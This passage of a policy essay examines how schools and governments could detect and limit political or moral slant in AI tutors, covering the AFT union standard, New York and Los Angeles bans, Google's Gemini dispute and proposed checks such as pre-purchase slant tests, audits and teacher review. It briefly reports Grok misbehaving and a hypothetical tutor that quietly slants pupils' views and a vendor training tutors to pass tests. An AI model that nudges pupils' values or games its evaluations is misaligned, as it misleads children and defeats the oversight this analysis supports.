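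UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, also published guidance in 2023 that is not binding on governments. It warned that generative AI could narrow the range of opinions people encounter and make marginalised voices even less visible. It recommended a minimum age of 13 for using AI chatbots in class.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not apply to schools, which buy software through districts and states, but it may affect them if companies adjust the models that tutors use. It would also miss unintended political bias. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude, so people who support those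 policies have reason to see it as partisan.

| Scheme | Is it binding? | Would it catch the fairness tutor? |
|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | Only if a school puts them in a contract | No, though the logs would help a school find the slant |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on suppliers, once the duties apply | Unlikely |
| China's content rules | Yes | Only if the slant departed from official values |
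| Australia's framework | No | Yes in principle, but nobody has to check |
| UNESCO's guidance | No | No, though it warns of the general problem |
| US purchasing order | On suppliers to federal agencies | Not if the slant was unintended |

American states have mostly given schools advice rather than binding rules. California's state superintendent, Thurmond, sent schools a model AI policy in 2026 with a note that compliance was not mandatory.

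### Contracts negotiated by a teachers' union

American school districts can now get enforceable rules by contract. On 7 September 2026, Microsoft signed the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), written by the National Academy for AI Instruction. The academy is a teacher-training project of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI partnered with the union to create the five-year, $23 million project (Education Week, 2026), which now writes rules for them. But in May the union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had been slow to sign because they would have to change their products.

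Anthropic signed the agreement in November. A district can enforce the standards only after adding them to its own contract with the company, although AFT (2026) announced that the agreement made them enforceable in thousands of schools. Keierleber reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding them to their contracts with Microsoft by early December. A district that adds them can cancel the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the rules, which gives it more power than an English school has under the government's standards alone.

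The standard is mostly about data. Companies may not sell pupils' or teachers' data, or use it for advertising or to train models. They also may not offer pupils features that simulate friendship or foster emotional dependence, and they must make clear when a pupil is dealing with AI.

In the standard, "bias" and "fairness" refer to whether a product works equally well for different groups, such as pupils with disabilities or those learning English. The fairness tutor would pass because it gives every group the same slanted help. The ban on misleading content wouldn't cover the tutor either, because it applies only to content the company *knows* is materially false or misleading.

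The standard also covers only AI designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose products such as search, which pupils probably use most, even if schools use them. According to *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026), Anthropic's safeguards apply to Claude for Teachers. Any slant in that product would reach pupils mainly through the worksheets and lesson plans their teachers make with it.

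Some of the privacy rules could make a slant harder to find. A company is not allowed to use pupils' conversations to "benchmark" a model, which seems to stop it from checking real lessons for a slant, even after removing names. The academy also intends to delete its own conversations at the end of each session. Other customers can choose to keep theirs for longer. They own the data and can export it, so a district could run its own check if it decided to do so before the records were deleted.

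The standard's rule on changes is more helpful. It requires a company to notify customers before making material changes to how the AI works, and to let them manage the settings. If the rule had applied to Grok in July 2025, xAI presumably still wouldn't have given notice, because it restored the old instructions by accident.

Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, objected that the standard sidesteps whether AI belongs in classrooms at all (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). He worried that schools would take good privacy as a reason to use a product. Schools could easily make the same mistake with values, by assuming that a tutor with a safety seal has passed a test for slant.

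### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium. It bars pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI in school and affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The ban covers AI tutors as well as chatbots, and 38 vendors have to remove AI features from their products, Chalkbeat reported. High schools can still run limited pilots, but companion chatbots are banned in every grade.

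Los Angeles went further the same week and barred pupils of all ages from generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. Until then, pupils aged 13 or older could use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The ban applies to an estimated 378,000 pupils on district laptops and tablets. It surprised some of those affected, including parents and school board members who heard about it at a committee meeting, The LA Local reported.

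A ban is the only one of these measures that would certainly stop the fairness tutor from reaching pupils in lessons. But it doesn't affect what pupils use at home, and teachers in New York can still plan lessons with AI, so slanted material can still reach a class. A ban may also be temporary. Both districts banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but by the following summer New York was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to Tech Policy Press.

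New York stressed safety and teaching by humans, while Los Angeles wanted time to review safeguards and how AI is used in teaching. Neither district gave political or moral influence as the main reason for its ban, though New York City Public Schools does warn families that AI can produce "inaccurate or biased information" and that pupils may skip thinking they need to do themselves. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that both bans grew out of parents' concern about educational technology in general, and that schools would struggle to enforce them because companies are building AI into so many products.

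### The dispute with Google

In August, Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who use Google Classroom. In early November it said it would turn off both Gemini and search by default in schools and let administrators switch each one back on. But search would come only with AI features, so from January, schools that refused the AI would lose the search engine too, according to LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools*.

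Google argued that it could no longer separate search from AI. Los Angeles did so within two weeks, at least for the AI summaries that appear above search results, probably by using another company's software. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed plug-ins for the same purpose. Hundreds of Google employees petitioned the company to let schools turn off AI without losing search, according to AsiaOne's *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

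Pressure on Google then grew. A member of the Los Angeles school board accused it of trying to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026). In early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate, and parents from eight states sued to have Gemini removed from Google's education products (Associated Press, *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools*, 2026).

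This dispute is mostly about learning and who controls the classroom. It matters for value transmission because several of the checks described below depend on a school being able to reject a product that fails. Google dominates American classrooms, and a district that depends on it for laptops, documents and homework can't easily leave over slanted summaries. A pupil who searches for the causes of a strike would get an AI answer without choosing to consult an AI. A district the size of Los Angeles could find a workaround, but a small rural one may not have the staff.

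### What parents and campaigners want

Most American parents want less AI in schools. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, commissioned a poll of 2,000 parents before the 2026–27 school year. Of those parents, 56% wanted schools to block pupils' use of AI completely, and about another quarter wanted less of it (Terry, 2026, *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*). These figures don't show whether parents are worried about their children's values, privacy or ability to write an essay.

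In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson petitioned for a moratorium in New York, objecting to tools that pupils use directly and to tools that mine their data. In April, more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a national pause, and Fortune (2026) reported that the union standard addresses many of their concerns.

Conservatives have raised political slant more directly. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, written for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Tutor and Butcher (2026) cite research showing that language models lean left and can change users' opinions. They want schools to get parents' consent before making sweeping changes in technology, let families opt out, and severely restrict chatbot tutors. But their case for restricting tutors rests on children's need for human contact and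 on chatbots that encouraged self-harm or sexual talk. To address the slant itself, they mainly propose telling teachers about it and including information about bias in educational content. That may not achieve much, because a general warning about AI bias had no detectable effect on adults in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

### Testing for slant before purchase

Before signing a contract, a school system could require the vendor to show how its tutor answers contested questions. The test would have to use the finished tutor, with its system prompt and course material. It should also include long conversations, since Gemini K–12 behaved worse in those.

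Testing a tutor this way is cheap. A tester needs about 200 replies to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a tutor that starts from fairness 60% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time, and software can collect those in an afternoon. Most of the cost is in choosing the questions and judging the answers, and a state or a group of districts could pay for that once for all its schools. People may have to do the judging, because Tutor and Butcher cite a finding that AI systems can't reliably assess ideological content the way humans do.

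Testing also raises no privacy problem, because the testers can invent the pupils.

A test for political slant is risky because whoever writes it decides what counts as neutral. China's question bank is such a test, used before release to keep answers in line with the government. An elected government could impose a milder version by counting any mention of racism, or of religion, as bias. A school system can reduce this risk by having people with different politics judge a tutor's answers and passing the tutor if both sides find it fair, instead of comparing its answers with ones a ministry has approved. It should also publish the questions, but only after the test, so that vendors can't train their tutors to pass.

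### Notice of model changes

A test for slant goes out of date when the model changes. Giving notice of a change costs a vendor almost nothing, involves no pupil data and gives a government little opportunity to impose its views.

Notice also does little by itself. Under the union standard, a company can give notice by email, through an administrative portal or on a website, and a busy school may never read it. The company also judges which changes are material. It might not think one new line asking the tutor to be more engaging is worth mentioning, yet xAI blamed a similar line for part of Grok's behaviour. Notice would be more useful if it automatically triggered a repeat of the slant test and the vendor kept the old version running until the results came in. Some vendors couldn't promise to keep it running, because the company that makes the model decides when to retire it.

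### Logs open to parents

Parents can see what a textbook teaches by reading it, and letting them read their child's conversations with an AI tutor would give them similar evidence. Storage is cheap, and suppliers are already expected to keep records under England's standards.

Letting parents read the full log is the most intrusive of the proposals for pupils. A 15-year-old may ask a tutor about contraception, or about leaving her family's religion, and she may stop asking if her parents can read every word. The log could even put a child in danger, for example if she has described violence at home. Access should depend on age, because a parent has a good reason to see what a tutor tells a seven-year-old about a story, but a weaker reason to read a sixth-former's questions about politics.

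A log of one child's conversations with the tutor is also unlikely to reveal a slant in its answers. Parents would learn more from a public page showing a few hundred of the tutor's replies to standard questions, which would not disclose any child's conversations.

Another risk is that a government could easily use a central store of conversations to identify dissenting families, since it would show what millions of children think about their rulers. Keeping the logs in each district and deleting them after about a year would limit this risk but leave enough time for complaints.

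### Independent audits

Several schemes already mention audits, but auditors mostly examine things other than the values an AI tutor conveys. The union standard requires certificates for information security, privacy and the management of AI. A company could earn all of them without an auditor reading any of the tutor's lessons. Microsoft doesn't expect to have its certificate for AI management until the end of 2027.

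The standard's equity study is a better model. Within 12 months, each company must pay for peer-reviewed research into how AI products perform for different groups of pupils. The academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, and the company may not edit, delay or suppress what they publish. A similar study of political and moral slant would cost much more than a purchasing test, perhaps as much as a large university project, but one study could serve every school that uses the product. The main weakness is that only the academy can enforce the promise of an equity study, so a district or parent could do nothing if the study never appeared.

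Auditors who want to examine real lessons will need access to pupils' conversations, with names removed. Even without her name, a child who writes about her village, her illness and her brother's trial is easy to identify. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the school district's own computers and taking away only totals.

A government's influence over audits of AI tutors depends on who appoints and pays the auditors. An inspectorate that reports to a minister could be lenient with a tutor that praises the minister's policies. Audits by two bodies with different political sympathies would be harder to influence, and any disagreement between them would be informative.

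### Review by teachers

In the Eedi trial, a person read every message before the pupil saw it. This kind of review catches errors and rudeness, but few schools could afford it.

Reading the messages afterwards takes less time. The Tennessee pupils sent about 160 messages each over a school year, so a class of 25 would produce about 4,000. At 20 seconds per exchange, a teacher could read them all in about 22 hours. But those messages were mostly short and about mathematics. If each pupil used a history tutor twice a week, for 20 exchanges at a time, the class would produce 36,000 exchanges over 36 weeks. Reading them at the same pace would take 200 hours.

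A teacher could read a random sample instead, but a slant like the one in the biased behaviour plans shows only when someone compares whole sets. Even then, a teacher who shares the tutor's slant may see nothing odd. Teachers would probably be more useful for correcting the slant's effect than for detecting it. For example, they could have the class compare what the tutor told each pupil about the voting age, and pupils who received the same opening would notice it themselves.

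Having teachers read pupils' chats reduces privacy only modestly, since teachers already read pupils' work, but pupils should know that someone may read their chats. This is also the hardest check for a government to take over, because it would need the support of thousands of teachers, many of whom disagree with it.

### Long-term studies

None of these checks would show whether a tutor changes what pupils value. For that, researchers would have to ask pupils about their moral and civic views before they start using a tutor and for several years afterwards.

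A government or a large foundation would probably have to fund any study big enough to detect an effect as small as the one in the eight-week experiment. A government funder might also learn which wording changes children's minds most effectively, so the researchers should publish their plan in advance and keep control of the results, as in the union's equity study.

The study would also create a record of named children's political and moral opinions. US federal law already requires parents' written consent before pupils have to answer a survey funded by the Education Department about political beliefs. Requiring consent protects families but can distort the results, because the parents most worried about their children's values may be the most likely to refuse.

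Researchers could start more cheaply by using the American bans to compare the civic attitudes of New York's younger pupils with those of pupils in a similar city that has kept its AI tutors. They would have to begin before the moratorium ends at the close of the school year. Any difference is likely to be small, since pupils rarely open school tutors and can still use chatbots at home.
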